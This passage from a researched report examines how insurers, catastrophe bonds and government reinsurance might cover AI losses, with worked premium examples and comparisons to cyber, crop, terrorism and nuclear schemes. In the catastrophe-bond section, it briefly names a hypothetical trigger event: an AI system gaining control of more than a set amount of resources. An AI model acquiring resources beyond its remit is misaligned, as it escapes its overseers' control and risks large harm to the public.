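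Insurers can limit moral hazard by having the client bear part of the loss, but this gives the client less protection. They can also try to observe the client's precautions. According to Francis-Pike and colleagues, underwriters have begun to ask for evidence of staff training, rules on acceptable use and human review of AI output. A company can document all of these and still let employees approve whatever the model produces.

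### Cover that pays when a model misses a measured standard

Munich Re, the German reinsurer, avoids many of these problems by insuring something it can measure. It has sold aiSure since 2018, when it wrote its first policy for a fraud-detection model. Banham (2022) reports that the product had few buyers at first, but Munich Re had enough business by 2021 to form a dedicated team.

In the simplest version, a company that sells an AI tool guarantees its customer a certain level of accuracy. If the tool falls short, the company must compensate the customer, and the insurance reimburses the company. The insurer Mosaic offers up to 15 million euros of this cover with Munich Re, and Mosaic's Dennis Bertram gave examples in The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*. A fraud detector might have to catch at least 98 percent of fraudulent transactions, or a valuation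 model might have to come within 10 percent of a house's final sale price. The policy states the threshold, and the insurer compares the model's predictions with what happened.

Suppose a bank faces 10,000 frauds a year that cost $500 each, and a software company guarantees that its model will catch 98 percent of them. The guarantee allows 200 misses. If the model catches only 95 percent, it misses 500, and a policy covering the extra 300 would pay $150,000. Nobody has to prove negligence or explain the misses. If the model's true accuracy were still 98 percent, chance alone would seldom push the misses above about 230. A result of 500 would therefore mean that either the model or the frauds had changed, which is the main risk the insurer takes.

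Munich Re sets the premium in two steps. It first examines how the client built the model and what could go wrong with it, such as training data that does not represent the cases the model will be used on. It then uses the model's past results to estimate how likely the model is to underperform. A more accurate and stable model costs less to insure. Munich Re told Emerj, an AI research firm, that it cannot guarantee performance if the client uses the model outside the agreed purposes.

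This design meets several of Berliner's criteria:

- **Predictability and average loss.** The insurer estimates the chance of a shortfall from the model's own record, and each error tends to be small. Munich Re describes the cover as suited to frequent losses of low severity.
- **Maximum possible loss.** The policy limit caps what the insurer can owe to one client.
- **Information asymmetry.** The insurer inspects the model before selling the policy and later sees its results. The client could still neglect the model once it has cover, although the poorer results would show up in the data and probably in the next premium.
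- **Legal restrictions.** Bertram says regulators are comfortable with the product because it reimburses payments that a company owes under a contract, which insurers have long done.

The independence of losses is less certain. Models that companies trained on their own data will often fail for separate reasons, but a new type of fraud could defeat many fraud detectors in the same month. If more clients build their tools on the same foundation model, one faulty update could make many of those tools miss their thresholds at once.

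Munich Re offers aiSure to companies that sell AI or use it in their own work. *Insuring AI* (Prosiegel, 2023) lists both large corporations and technology startups among the clients. One client is TWAICE, a German company whose software estimates the health of electric-vehicle batteries, according to Carrier Management (2022). To qualify for the threshold version, a company needs records that compare its model's predictions with the outcomes. A battery's health eventually becomes clear, and a house's price is known once it sells. Most chatbot answers have no such outcome, and a startup with a new product may have no records at all.

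Munich Re insures generative AI, including against false answers and copyright claims, and sells another version for lawsuits alleging discrimination. But when a policy pays for a lawsuit, disputes over fault and the size of the loss return. Disputes can also arise when the AI's task is measurable. In an example from Munich Re, a bank replaces its property valuers with an AI model. The insurance pays if the model makes a mistake that a human valuer would not have made, so someone has to decide what a human valuer would have done.

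### What happened with cyber insurance

Cyber insurers also started without claims records or a good way to inspect their clients. According to Jia and colleagues, the first policies, in the late 1990s, covered little and had very low limits. CSIS estimates that the market took about 20 years to mature and says insurers never developed a reliable way to verify their clients' security.

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) explain how this happened in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*. Insurers relied mainly on long questionnaires, which could not show how well a client had carried out each precaution. For example, a company could truthfully say it required a second proof of identity at login, even if it had forgotten to turn this on for some old accounts. Most insurers set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, so better security did little to lower the price. The jump in ransomware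 claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, and they raised premiums sharply.

Cyber insurers also had trouble gathering records, because companies did not report many attacks. Schwarcz and Wolff add that insurers may avoid collecting details of an incident, since people suing the client could obtain them and use them in court. Both problems are likely to recur with AI. Schwarcz and Wolff think AI changes too fast for insurers to predict its errors, even though these are more often accidents than attacks and so should be easier to predict. They make an exception for narrow fields where companies have used AI for some time, and give performance guarantees as an example.

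Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They note that cyber insurance also began with a few small policies and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States alone. The NAIC puts the worldwide total at nearly $15 billion in 2024, so the two figures must be calculated differently. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an essay on the OECD's AI website, credits cyber insurers' requirements with improving security in many companies, though it gives no measurements. Schwarcz and Wolff, however, say that insurers struggled even to identify which precautions mattered most.

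These writers partly answer different questions. Schwarcz and Wolff ask whether insurance makes companies safer, and they accept that pricing by size and industry may be enough to keep insurers solvent. Abraham and Sharkey ask whether a market will develop. Cyber insurance suggests that a private market can survive for a long time with poor information if insurers keep coverage limits low and can raise prices that turn out to be too low.

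Better records would still help, and CSIS proposes a federal database of AI incidents modeled on the system US aviation workers use to report safety problems. Until such a database exists, AI insurers may have to correct their prices after claims arrive, as cyber insurers did. This could work for chatbot errors and outages, because most claims would arrive within months, in time for the insurer to charge more at the next renewal. It would work less well for hiring software, where lawsuits may come years later.

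## Narrowing a correlated risk with policy terms and private capital

By Valgren's figures, a wheat farmer with hail insurance still bore more than 96 percent of his average losses. Which perils an insurer covered mattered more than how few it covered. The company that failed in 1920 had also narrowed its coverage, but it dropped hail and kept drought and, through its price terms, grain-price risk. Both of these affect many farms at once.

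AI insurers can also choose which perils to cover. They can cap what they pay, leave policyholders with more of each loss, or pay someone else to take part of the risk. All of these reduce what the insurer pays in a bad year, but some do so by leaving the cost with policyholders.

### Naming the covered perils

Insurers have begun to divide AI risk by peril. Leung and colleagues found Munich Re most visible in cover for model drift (a model losing accuracy as conditions change), Armilla and some Lloyd's insurers in cover for false answers, and Coalition in cover for the cost of responding to deepfakes. In September 2026 the insurer CFC wrote AI explicitly into its intellectual property policy (McGee 2026, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*).

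Insurers don't always name the most common perils. Leung and colleagues describe a companion study of 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products advertised cover for model drift, which caused none of the incidents, while three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent peril. Drift seldom makes the news, so public records probably miss much of it. Still, the hail companies made a similar choice when they insured a peril they could verify but not drought.

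Naming a peril limits accumulation only if the peril tends to strike one client at a time. Hail is a local cause of loss, but a false answer is a symptom that could come from one company's careless setup or from an update that affects every customer of a model provider. A policy that covers "false answers" covers both, so the insurer has to control the risk from shared updates in some other way.

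### Limits and retentions in the example

The earlier example had 10,000 policies, each covering a $100,000 loss, and a 1 percent chance each year of an event that hits half the policyholders. The table shows how different terms change the result, with the same 8 percent return on capital.

| Terms | Cost of 1-in-200 year | Premium before expenses | Premium per dollar of expected claims | Paid per dollar lost in the shared event |
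|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cover | $507.5 million | $59.0 million | $3.00 | $1.00 |
| Limit of $50,000 per policy | $253.8 million | $29.5 million | $3.00 | $0.50 |
| Annual limit of $100 million across all policies | $100 million | $22.6 million | $1.40 | $0.20 |
| Limit of $20,000 per policy for shared-cause losses only | $107.5 million | $23.3 million | $1.50 | $0.20 |
| Shared-cause losses excluded | $18 million | $15.3 million | $1.00 | nothing |

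**Lower limits and higher retentions.** Halving the limit on each policy halves the premium, but it also halves the cover, so buyers get no better value. A $50,000 retention would have the same effect here, because every loss is $100,000. Retentions help more when a shared event causes many small losses. If an outage cost 5,000 companies $15,000 each, the insurer would owe $75 million without a retention and nothing with a $20,000 one. High retentions and waiting periods helped keep insurers' losses from the CrowdStrike outage low.

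If the insurer limits its total annual payout across all policies to $100 million, it still pays about $15 million in an ordinary year and pays $100 million in the year of the shared event. Expected claims fall to $15.9 million, and the insurer needs $84.1 million of capital, which costs $6.7 million a year. The premium is therefore $22.6 million.

In the year of the shared event, claims total $507.5 million and $100 million is available to pay them, so claimants receive about 20 cents on the dollar. A company that lost $100,000 gets about $19,700 and bears the other $80,300. Policyholders bear $407.5 million in total, some of which would pass to their lenders and customers if companies failed.

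Policyholders gain from the limit on average, since each saves about $3,600 a year and gives up cover that would pay an average of about $400 a year. The saving is larger because most of it is the cost of capital that the insurer would hardly ever use. A company that could survive an $80,300 loss should probably accept the limit, but one that could not would lose most of its cover in the year it needed it most.

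An annual limit also has two practical problems. In the bad year, the 75 companies with losses unrelated to the shared event also receive only 20 cents on the dollar. And the insurer cannot calculate anyone's share until it knows the total, which could take years if the claims are lawsuits over hiring software.

The policies in the fourth row of the table avoid both problems for about $0.7 million more in premium, because each states in advance what it pays for a shared-cause loss. But the insurer has to decide which losses share a cause. According to Trout and colleagues, billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers counted as one event or two. Courts have traditionally looked at whether losses were close in time and place, which helps little when one model makes similar errors at companies around the world. Trout and colleagues suggest that AI policies specify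 what makes losses related, for example by stating whether similar false answers caused by one bad dataset count as a single loss.

### Excluding failures that begin with an AI provider

The cheapest option in the table is to exclude shared-cause losses altogether. Trout and colleagues consider this the most workable approach for now. They would exclude losses that start with the model's supplier, including those from outages, defects and the model's false answers. Cyber insurers already exclude some widespread losses, such as those from war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure.

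It is hard to show where a failure began. Suppose a shop's chatbot starts promising refunds too readily. The provider may have changed the model, the shop may have changed the chatbot's instructions, or the chatbot may have read an outdated refund page. The exclusion applies only in the first case. To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs records of which model version answered each shopper, what instructions it had and which documents it read. Trout and colleagues say that without such logs it is often impossible to distinguish a model's error from a business's mistake in setting it up.

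In the United States the insurer generally has to prove that an exclusion applies, so missing logs favor the policyholder. In the example, an insurer that relied on the exclusion would collect $15.3 million in premiums and hold about $3 million of capital. If the shared event happened and the insurer could not prove the event's origin in 10 percent of 5,000 claims, it would owe an extra $50 million and would probably fail. An insurer could reduce this risk by making good logs a condition of cover, but small companies may not be able to keep them.

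Outages are easier to exclude than false answers, because the main providers publish records of when their services went down. An insurer could also cover outages with a separate price and limit, which is harder to do for false answers. Excluding every error that begins in the model would leave the buyer covered mainly for its own setup mistakes, which may be much less cover than it wanted.

### Reinsurance, pools and insurers owned by their customers

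The annual limit leaves $407.5 million with policyholders, and another party could cover that layer for a price. The obvious candidate is a reinsurer whose other risks, such as hurricanes, have little to do with AI. But Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers one AI provider's failure across many insurers. They expect insurers to use more modest measures first, such as Munich Re's limit on each performance guarantee and the regular reports it gets from clients, which can show early that several models are failing together.

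Insurers could also form a pool that they all pay into and that pays out when claims from a named provider's failure pass a set total. A pool does little to reduce each member's loss when the same event hits all of them. If twenty insurers each had the example's 10,000 policies and one event hit half of all their clients, the pool would owe about $10 billion, and each member's share would still be $507.5 million. Pooling helps if members' clients depend on different providers, or if the members bring capital that also backs unrelated business. Leung and colleagues add that insurers would struggle to define who belongs in a pool for companies that use AI.

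Firms can also insure themselves through a captive, an insurance company owned by the firm or group of firms it covers. A group of hospitals using similar diagnostic software, for example, could pay for small losses through a captive and buy reinsurance for large ones. The owners would know more about each other's precautions than an outside insurer could, and they would bear the cost of carelessness, so adverse selection and moral hazard should be milder. Their losses would still be correlated, and might be more so than in an ordinary insurer's portfolio if all the hospitals used the same model.

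Trout and colleagues propose that the developers of the most advanced AI models form a mutual insurer to cover each other against catastrophes. Their precedent is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual that is owned by nuclear power companies, employs its own engineers and inspects plants. Pooling makes more sense here because a disaster at one developer need not mean a disaster at the others. However, developers' contracts leave most ordinary losses with their customers, so unless those contracts or the law changed, the mutual would pay little towards a shop's refunds or an accountant's bad advice.

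### Existing cyber catastrophe bonds

Insurers can also raise money from investors by selling catastrophe bonds. Investors put money into a special company, which holds it in safe assets, and the insurer pays them a yearly return. If a defined event happens, the insurer receives some or all of the money and the investors lose that amount. Otherwise the investors get it back when the bond ends.

Cyber insurers have used such bonds since January 2023, when Beazley completed what it calls the first, as Araullo reports in *Beazley adds $300m cyber cat bond as ILS strategy deepens*. The table shows five of the deals offered to institutional investors, taken from a Geneva Association list and from reports in the trade publication Artemis and The Royal Gazette. It omits two bonds that Beazley sold between December 2023 and late 2025.

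| Insurer | When sold | Size | When it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| AXIS | November 2023 | $75 million | Insurer's own losses from one event, over two years |
| Chubb | December 2023 | $150 million | Insurer's own losses from one event, over two years |
| Beazley | December 2023 | $140 million | Insurer's own losses from one event, over two years |
| Beazley | Late 2025 | $300 million | Insurer's own losses from one event, over three years |
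| Chubb | Late 2025 | $150 million | Insurer's total losses in a year |

Bonds of this kind provided $1.235 billion of cover at the end of 2025, up from $785 million a year earlier, according to AM Best figures reported by Artemis. Beazley then had $670 million of such bonds, plus more than $1 billion of ordinary reinsurance for very large cyber losses. It had planned to raise at least $200 million with its late 2025 bond but raised $300 million because of investor demand.

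By September 7, 2026, insurers had offered institutional investors no new cyber bonds that year (Evans 2026, *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time*). The rating agency S&P attributed the market's small size to plentiful ordinary reinsurance (Willard 2026, *Cyber ILS primed for future growth if traditional capacity constraints emerge*). In late November, Beazley began raising at least another $200 million (Evans 2026, *Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond*).

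These bonds may already cover some AI risk. Beazley's 2025 bond pays when a single cyber event costs Beazley more than a set amount, so an outage at an AI provider could count if Beazley's cyber policies covered it and the bond's terms did not exclude it. Chubb's newer bond suits AI losses better in one respect, because it adds up the whole year's losses and nobody has to show that they came from the same event.

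A bond that investors consider safe may pay insurers very rarely. *Existing cyber cat bonds structured to withstand Claude Mythos turbulence* (Willard, 2026) reports that the investment manager Man Group expects existing cyber bonds to withstand the disruption from Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. Insurers therefore should not count on these bonds to pay for that disruption.

### Proposals for AI catastrophe bonds

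Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose that AI developers sell catastrophe bonds to cover their liability for extreme harm. They estimate an expected loss of 2 percent of the investors' money a year and add four to six times that amount to compensate investors for the uncertainty, so developers would pay 10 to 14 percent of the money invested each year. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, the bonds could provide $350 million to $500 million of cover. Developers with better independent safety ratings would pay less.

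The same method prices the $407.5 million layer in the example. The event has a 1 percent chance, so investors would want 5 to 7 percent of the layer a year, or about $20 million to $29 million. With the $22.6 million premium, full cover would cost $43 million to $51 million, compared with $59 million when the insurer holds all the capital itself.

This saving depends heavily on the estimated chance of the event. If investors thought it was 2 percent, they would want $41 million to $57 million for the layer, while the insurer could carry it with its own capital for about $40 million. As in the earlier pricing example, doubling the chance barely raises the insurer's price but doubles the price of the bond. The price of a catastrophe bond is therefore most sensitive to the event's probability, which is the hardest number to estimate for AI.

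The event that triggers payment is another difficulty. Reti and Weil consider three kinds:

- **Court awards** match the developer's liability closely, but victims might wait years for the money and investors would not know whether they had lost it.
- **Measurable events**, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, allow quick payment. It is hard to choose events that reliably indicate a catastrophe.
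- **Industry-wide losses** above a set total avoid arguments over which developer was at fault. They also spread the cost of one developer's carelessness over the others, which weakens each developer's reason to be careful.

They suggest combining these, for example by setting money aside when a measurable failure occurs and releasing it after a court confirms liability. Swiss Re's 2023 cyber bond set a precedent for a trigger based on industry-wide losses, but using one for AI would require someone to decide which losses AI had caused.

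Coverage with a measurable trigger can also pay the wrong amount, a problem insurers call basis risk. Suppose a bond pays $100 million if a model provider is offline for more than 24 hours. A faulty update that leaves the model online but makes it give wrong answers could produce 5,000 claims and no payment. A 30-hour outage over a holiday weekend could trigger the full payment when few companies had lost anything. Area-yield reinsurance also has basis risk, but a state's average harvest tracks farmers' losses far better than hours offline track the cost of wrong answers. Leung and colleagues say no AI catastrophe bond exists yet because there is no accepted trigger.

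### How much AI cover companies can buy now

Armilla, a specialist AI insurer, raised its limit to $25 million per company in January 2026. Another specialist, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, offers $50 million to clients that pass an audit. Trout and colleagues say the largest companies will need ten to a hundred times as much, and that existing cover is expensive, often narrow, and in short supply.

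Even with a limit per client, an insurer can lose too much when one failure affects many clients. An insurer willing to lose up to $500 million from one model provider's failure could sell only ten $50 million policies to companies that depend on that provider. To cover thousands of companies, it would need much lower limits, a separate cap on losses from provider failures, or reinsurance.

AI developers can buy more, but still far less than they might owe. Reports in 2025 put OpenAI's cover at up to about $300 million, a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in its copyright settlement. In the most recent disclosure, its October 2026 filing for a share sale, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover and revealed that it has promised some other parties unlimited compensation for certain losses, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing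 admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Companies have a legal incentive to list every risk in such filings, so the warning does not show that insurers refused to offer more.

Ordinary business insurance may cover less AI-caused harm. CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed in 2026 to exclude AI from policies, and that state regulators had approved over 80 percent of such requests.

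### Whether private capital will carry the accumulation

Trout and colleagues think private markets could pay for catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, though with some strain, and that individual companies could have billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit from a larger market. The forecast depends on insurers sharing data and agreeing on standards. In the meantime, they recommend that insurers exclude provider failures.

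Sales of all kinds of catastrophe bonds reached $16.1 billion in 2026 by June 9 (Evans 2026, *Total catastrophe bond issuance hits $16.1bn YTD in 2026*), which suggests that investors have enough money. But insurers might lose $6 billion to $20 billion in an outage affecting a fifth of companies with cyber insurance, and the cyber bonds in place at the end of 2025 could have paid at most 20 percent of the low figure or 6 percent of the high one. Ordinary reinsurers would have to cover most of the rest.

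Investors may still avoid AI risk for other reasons. In Insurance Insider ILS's *Cyber cat bond market on slow and steady growth journey*, market sources say investors worry that one event could hit several cyber bonds at once, just as it could hit many of an insurer's policies. Reti and Weil point out that an AI disaster would probably also lower the price of AI companies' shares, so investors who held both those shares and bonds covering AI risk would lose on both. Some investors value hurricane catastrophe bonds because storms have little effect on the stock market.

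Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) doubt that insurers or bond investors can price AI catastrophes without records of past ones. They propose copying a yearly exercise that the US Treasury runs for terrorism insurance. In 2026 the Treasury asked insurers to estimate their losses if terrorists crashed a plane into data centers in Virginia and attacked a large cloud provider at about the same time. The exercise costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year, and at least 90 percent of the relevant insurers respond.

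An AI version would give insurers estimates of how many clients a provider's failure might affect and how much each might lose. In the example, those two numbers change an insurer's premium far more than the probability of the event does. Bond investors would still have to guess that probability, so the exercise would probably help reinsurers first.

Private capital therefore seems most likely to cover long outages at AI providers, because outages have a clear start and end and resemble the cloud failures that cyber insurers already model. It may later cover losses from faulty updates if policyholders keep good enough logs. It is least likely to cover losses from court rulings on AI tools, because lawsuits could continue long after a three-year bond is due to end.

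## Deciding when government reinsurance is needed and how to share losses

Some AI losses may be too large for private insurers, reinsurers and bond investors to pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) puts the upper limit of commercial insurance at $20 billion, roughly what Trout and colleagues think private markets could bear. An outage that hit a fifth of the companies with cyber insurance might cost insurers $6 billion to $20 billion, which might be just within that limit. At the same rate, an outage that hit half of them would cost $15 billion to $50 billion, which would probably exceed it.

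High premiums can stop a market at much smaller sums. In the example with 10,000 policies, the chance of a year with $507.5 million in claims raised the total premium from about $20 million to $59 million. Suppose the insurer paid the first $100 million of claims in any year and the government paid the rest, for a fee equal to its average cost of $4.1 million a year. Policyholders would pay $22.6 million to the insurer and $4.1 million to the government, or $26.7 million in all.

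Most of the saving comes from the cost of capital, because a government can borrow the money after the event instead of holding it in advance. The risk moves to taxpayers, who don't get the return that shareholders would demand for bearing it. If the true chance of the event is 2 percent instead of 1 percent, taxpayers lose about $4.1 million a year on average.

The federal crop program goes much further than a backstop of this kind.

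### How the crop agreement divides losses

The Federal Crop Insurance Corporation's *Standard Reinsurance Agreement* (2026) sets the terms for policies sold from July 2026 to June 2027. In each state, a company keeps 20 percent of premiums and claims on policies in the Assigned Risk Fund and passes the rest to the government. This fund can hold up to 75 percent of the company's premium in a state. The company has to choose which policies to put in it within about a month of the farmers' deadline for buying cover, usually long before anyone knows how good the harvest will be. All other policies go into the Commercial Fund, where the company keeps at least 35 percent of premiums and claims.

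If claims on the part the company keeps exceed the premiums, the government also pays some of that loss. The table shows the company's share at each loss ratio. Group 1 is Illinois, Indiana, Iowa, Minnesota and Nebraska, and Groups 2 and 3 make up the other 45 states.

| Part of the loss ratio | Commercial Fund, Group 1 | Commercial Fund, Groups 2 and 3 | Assigned Risk Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 160 percent | 65% | 42.5% | 7.5% |
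| 160 to 220 percent | 45% | 20% | 6% |
| 220 to 500 percent | 10% | 5% | 3% |
| Above 500 percent | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Company's loss at 300 percent, as a share of retained premium** | **74%** | **41.5%** | **10.5%** |
| **Largest possible loss, as a share of retained premium** | **94%** | **51.5%** | **16.5%** |

Suppose a drought pushes a company's loss ratio in Iowa to 300 percent. On the policies it keeps in the Commercial Fund, claims exceed premiums by 200 percent of premium. The company bears 65 percent of the first 60 points, which is 39 points, then 45 percent of the next 60, which is 27, and 10 percent of the last 80, which is 8. It loses 74 percent of its retained premium instead of 200 percent.

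The company then adds up its gains and losses across all states and both funds and passes 6.5 percent of the total to the government. If Iowa were its only business, its loss would fall from 74 to about 69 percent of retained premium. In a Group 2 or 3 state, the loss would fall from 41.5 to about 39 percent.

The minimum retention reduces the company's loss further. If it sold $100 million of policies in Iowa and kept 35 percent, it would have $35 million of premium and $105 million of claims. After the final step, it would lose about $24 million of the total $200 million shortfall, and the government would pay the other $176 million, or 88 percent. If the company had put the same policies in the Assigned Risk Fund (ignoring the 75 percent limit), it would have lost about $2 million.

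In 2012 the loss ratio in Illinois was 445 percent. Under today's terms, a company with that result in the Commercial Fund would lose 88.5 percent of its retained premium before the final step, compared with 345 percent without government reinsurance. The company can also buy private reinsurance for the losses it still bears.

### How the crop program goes beyond a backstop

The government starts paying as soon as claims exceed premiums, so it covers moderately bad years as well as disasters. In return it takes part of the company's gains. In Groups 2 and 3, the company keeps 97.5 percent of the gain when its loss ratio is between 65 and 100 percent. If its loss ratio is 70 percent one year and 130 percent the next, claims equal premiums over the two years, but the company gains 29.25 percent of a year's retained premium in the first year and loses only 12.75 percent in the second. The net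 gain, 16.5 percent of a year's retained premium, comes from the government.

In Group 1 the company would gain only 3 percent, because it keeps 75 percent of such gains and bears more of the losses. These terms probably reflect how profitable the Corn Belt usually is for insurers. *Cashing In on Federal Crop Insurance* (2026), by Taxpayers for Common Sense, an advocacy group that wants lower subsidies, reports that from 2021 to 2025 Illinois farmers received 62 cents in claims for every dollar they paid, while the national average was $2.30.

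The government also pays the companies' running costs, at 18.5 percent of premium on the main kind of revenue policy and 21.9 percent on most other policies for individual farms, subject to an overall cap. It pays slightly more in states where the loss ratio exceeds 120 percent. All this is in addition to the subsidy for farmers' premiums.

In exchange, the companies must charge the government's rates, accept every eligible farmer, and show that they could survive heavy losses across the country. The agreement also limits what they pay their agents, normally to 80 percent of the money the companies receive for running costs. American Growers, the insurer that failed in 2002, had paid its agents high commissions.

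In the AI example, these terms would cost taxpayers more than a backstop would. Suppose the insurer charged $20 million for its 10,000 policies and kept all of them under Group 1 terms. In an ordinary year, claims would be $15 million and the insurer would keep about $3.5 million of the remaining $5 million. In the year of the shared event, it would lose about $18 million and the government would pay about $470 million. On average, the insurer would earn $3.3 million a year and the government would lose $3.2 million. Policyholders would pay $2,000 each, compared with $2,670 under the backstop. Taxpayers would cover about half of the difference, and the insurer would cover the rest by accepting a smaller margin, since it would need much less capital.

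A government would struggle to copy the crop program for AI even if it accepted the cost. It would have to write standard policies and set rates for chatbots, hiring tools and accounting software, whose risks insurers cannot yet price with confidence.

### Terrorism and nuclear accidents

Two other federal schemes, for terrorism and nuclear power, are closer to a pure backstop. Congress created the terrorism program in 2002. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, most states let insurers exclude terrorism from commercial policies, according to the Office of Senator Gallego. Insurance Journal's *Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Introduced in Senate Committee* (2026) reports that construction projects stopped because lenders required terrorism coverage. The nuclear scheme dates from 1957, when private insurers had declined to cover commercial nuclear power on their own.

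| | Crop insurance | Terrorism | Nuclear accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes the government pay | A company's claims exceed its premiums in a state | The treasury secretary certifies an act of terrorism, and losses are large enough | Damage exceeds what insurers and the nuclear industry must pay |
| Who pays first | The company and the government together | Insurers, up to a deductible | Insurers, up to about $500 million |
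| Who pays next | The government, in growing proportion | Mostly the government | Nuclear companies together, up to about $13 billion |

Nuclear companies pay their $13 billion only after an accident, so they don't have to set the money aside in advance. This works because an accident at one plant leaves the owners of the others able to pay. The same arrangement might work less well for AI, which has far fewer leading developers. If five of them had to raise $20 billion after a disaster, each would owe $4 billion, perhaps just as investors were losing confidence in all of them.

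Trout and colleagues say the nuclear scheme has earned the government a modest profit. They call the terrorism program a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has made insured companies less careful.

The terrorism program may already cover a few AI losses, because the treasury secretary can certify a cyberattack as terrorism. If terrorists used an AI model to shut down a cloud provider, insurers might be able to claim. They could not claim for losses from a faulty update, an adverse court ruling or an ordinary criminal attack.

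### Proposals for AI

Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, proposes three tiers of coverage. Developers of the most advanced models would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry-run pool would pay for recurring but non-catastrophic losses, and the federal government would reinsure extreme losses. Stetler's precedents include crop insurance, as well as insurance for nuclear power, terrorism, floods and medical malpractice.

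The crop program gives this plan limited support. Federal reinsurance did not persuade many farmers to buy coverage, and participation passed 80 percent only after Congress raised premium subsidies. Stetler would solve the participation problem by making insurance compulsory. A requirement is easier to impose on a few large developers than on hundreds of thousands of farmers, but it would do little for the many companies that only use AI.

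CSIS proposes a federal backstop modeled on the nuclear scheme. Insurers and developers would pay first, the industry would raise a second layer after the event, and the government would cover losses beyond both. CSIS says Trout and colleagues have sketched an AI version with about $500 million in the first layer and a pool in the low tens of billions, close to the nuclear figures. Congress would prepare the law now but activate the federal layer later. Before activation, a federal database would collect AI incidents, and state and federal officials would map which AI losses companies cannot insure. CSIS warns that without such data Congress would be setting up a backstop "in the dark".

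In the version Trout and colleagues describe, the government would charge for its promise and could require developers to improve security and be more open. It could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests, for example of whether a model helps people make biological weapons. No private evaluator could produce those scores.

Cristian Trout, who led that work, had earlier proposed leaving insurers out. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) argues for a compulsory government program that would cover developers against disasters in return for a fee on each large training run. The fee would depend on how dangerous surveyed experts thought the model was. The survey would include developers, even though they would gain by understating the risk.

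To encourage honesty, the survey would also ask respondents to predict one another's answers, and would pay more for answers that proved more common than the group predicted. For example, if respondents expected 10 percent of the group to call a disaster likely and 25 percent did, those who called it likely would earn a bonus. In theory, truthful answers earn the most as long as most other respondents are truthful, so Trout would have independent experts greatly outnumber developers. The government could also ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

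Most of these schemes would protect developers, or the victims who sue them. Like a mutual owned by developers, they would do little for the insurers of companies that use AI, because developers' contracts leave most ordinary losses with those companies. The CSIS proposal comes closest to reinsuring those insurers, because its backstop would cover correlated losses across many policyholders.

### The order in which schemes may appear

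Leung and colleagues compared six ways to handle the failure of an AI provider and ranked them by how soon they expect each to develop.

| Order | Arrangement | What would trigger it | Effect on care |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Providers promise to compensate customers for certain claims | A claim under the contract | Little harm |
| 2 | Customers keep a second provider ready | An outage report or failed test | Good, if the second provider can really take over |
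| 3 | Companies insure themselves through a captive or mutual | Members' claims from a list of AI incidents | Moderate risk of carelessness |
| 4 | Insurers share losses in a reinsurance pool | Total claims from a named provider's failure | Moderate risk of carelessness |
| 5 | Investors buy catastrophe bonds | An outage, a withdrawn model or a set total of claims | Little harm, but the bond may pay the wrong amount |
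| 6 | Government pays above a set level | Official certification and a set total of losses | Greatest risk of carelessness |

The ranking is a forecast, not a recommendation. The government has the greatest capacity to pay, but Leung and colleagues put it last because it needs political support and no AI loss has yet forced politicians to act. Providers' promises and backup providers come first because companies can arrange them by contract. Interest in mutuals is also growing. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual that would set standards for the developers that own it, review their incidents and pay for safety research.

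Some of these arrangements are already developing out of order. Beazley's cyber bonds may cover certain AI outages, but nobody has formed a reinsurance pool. One large loss could change the order much more. Congress created the terrorism program little more than a year after the 2001 attacks, and the federal crop program after the droughts of 1934 and 1936, without waiting for private pools and bonds to develop.

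The nuclear scheme is the exception, because Congress passed it without waiting for a disaster. Electric companies would not build plants without cover, so the government had a reason to act early. AI developers have kept building with far less insurance than they might need, so they have less reason to ask for a similar scheme.

### What Washington is considering

No bill for federal reinsurance of AI losses appears to have reached Congress by early December 2026, though lawmakers have proposed such programs for other risks. Insurance Journal's *Senator Schiff Brings Back Idea of Federal Reinsurance Program* (2025) describes a bill that would put $50 billion of federal money into a fund for natural disasters. The government would cover an insurer's losses above a threshold of no more than 40 percent of its probable maximum loss from each peril.

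The Trump administration prefers to rely on lawsuits to address AI harms. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). But courts have few precedents for deciding whether a model's developer or its user should pay. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

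If more victims sued developers, fewer claims would fall on users' insurers, reducing their accumulation of losses. But victims might go unpaid more often, since developers' insurance would cover only a small part of a multibillion-dollar judgment. Stronger liability could lead developers to seek a government backstop, much as electric companies wanted cover before they built nuclear plants.

Trout and colleagues argue that the government should not wait. They estimate that the 2001 attacks cost about $150 billion in today's money, including $42 billion for destroyed property and $14 billion for lives lost. Fear caused most of the rest, and the sudden withdrawal of insurance made it worse. An AI catastrophe with $100 billion in direct damage might similarly cost the economy trillions if insurers stopped covering AI and companies stopped using it.

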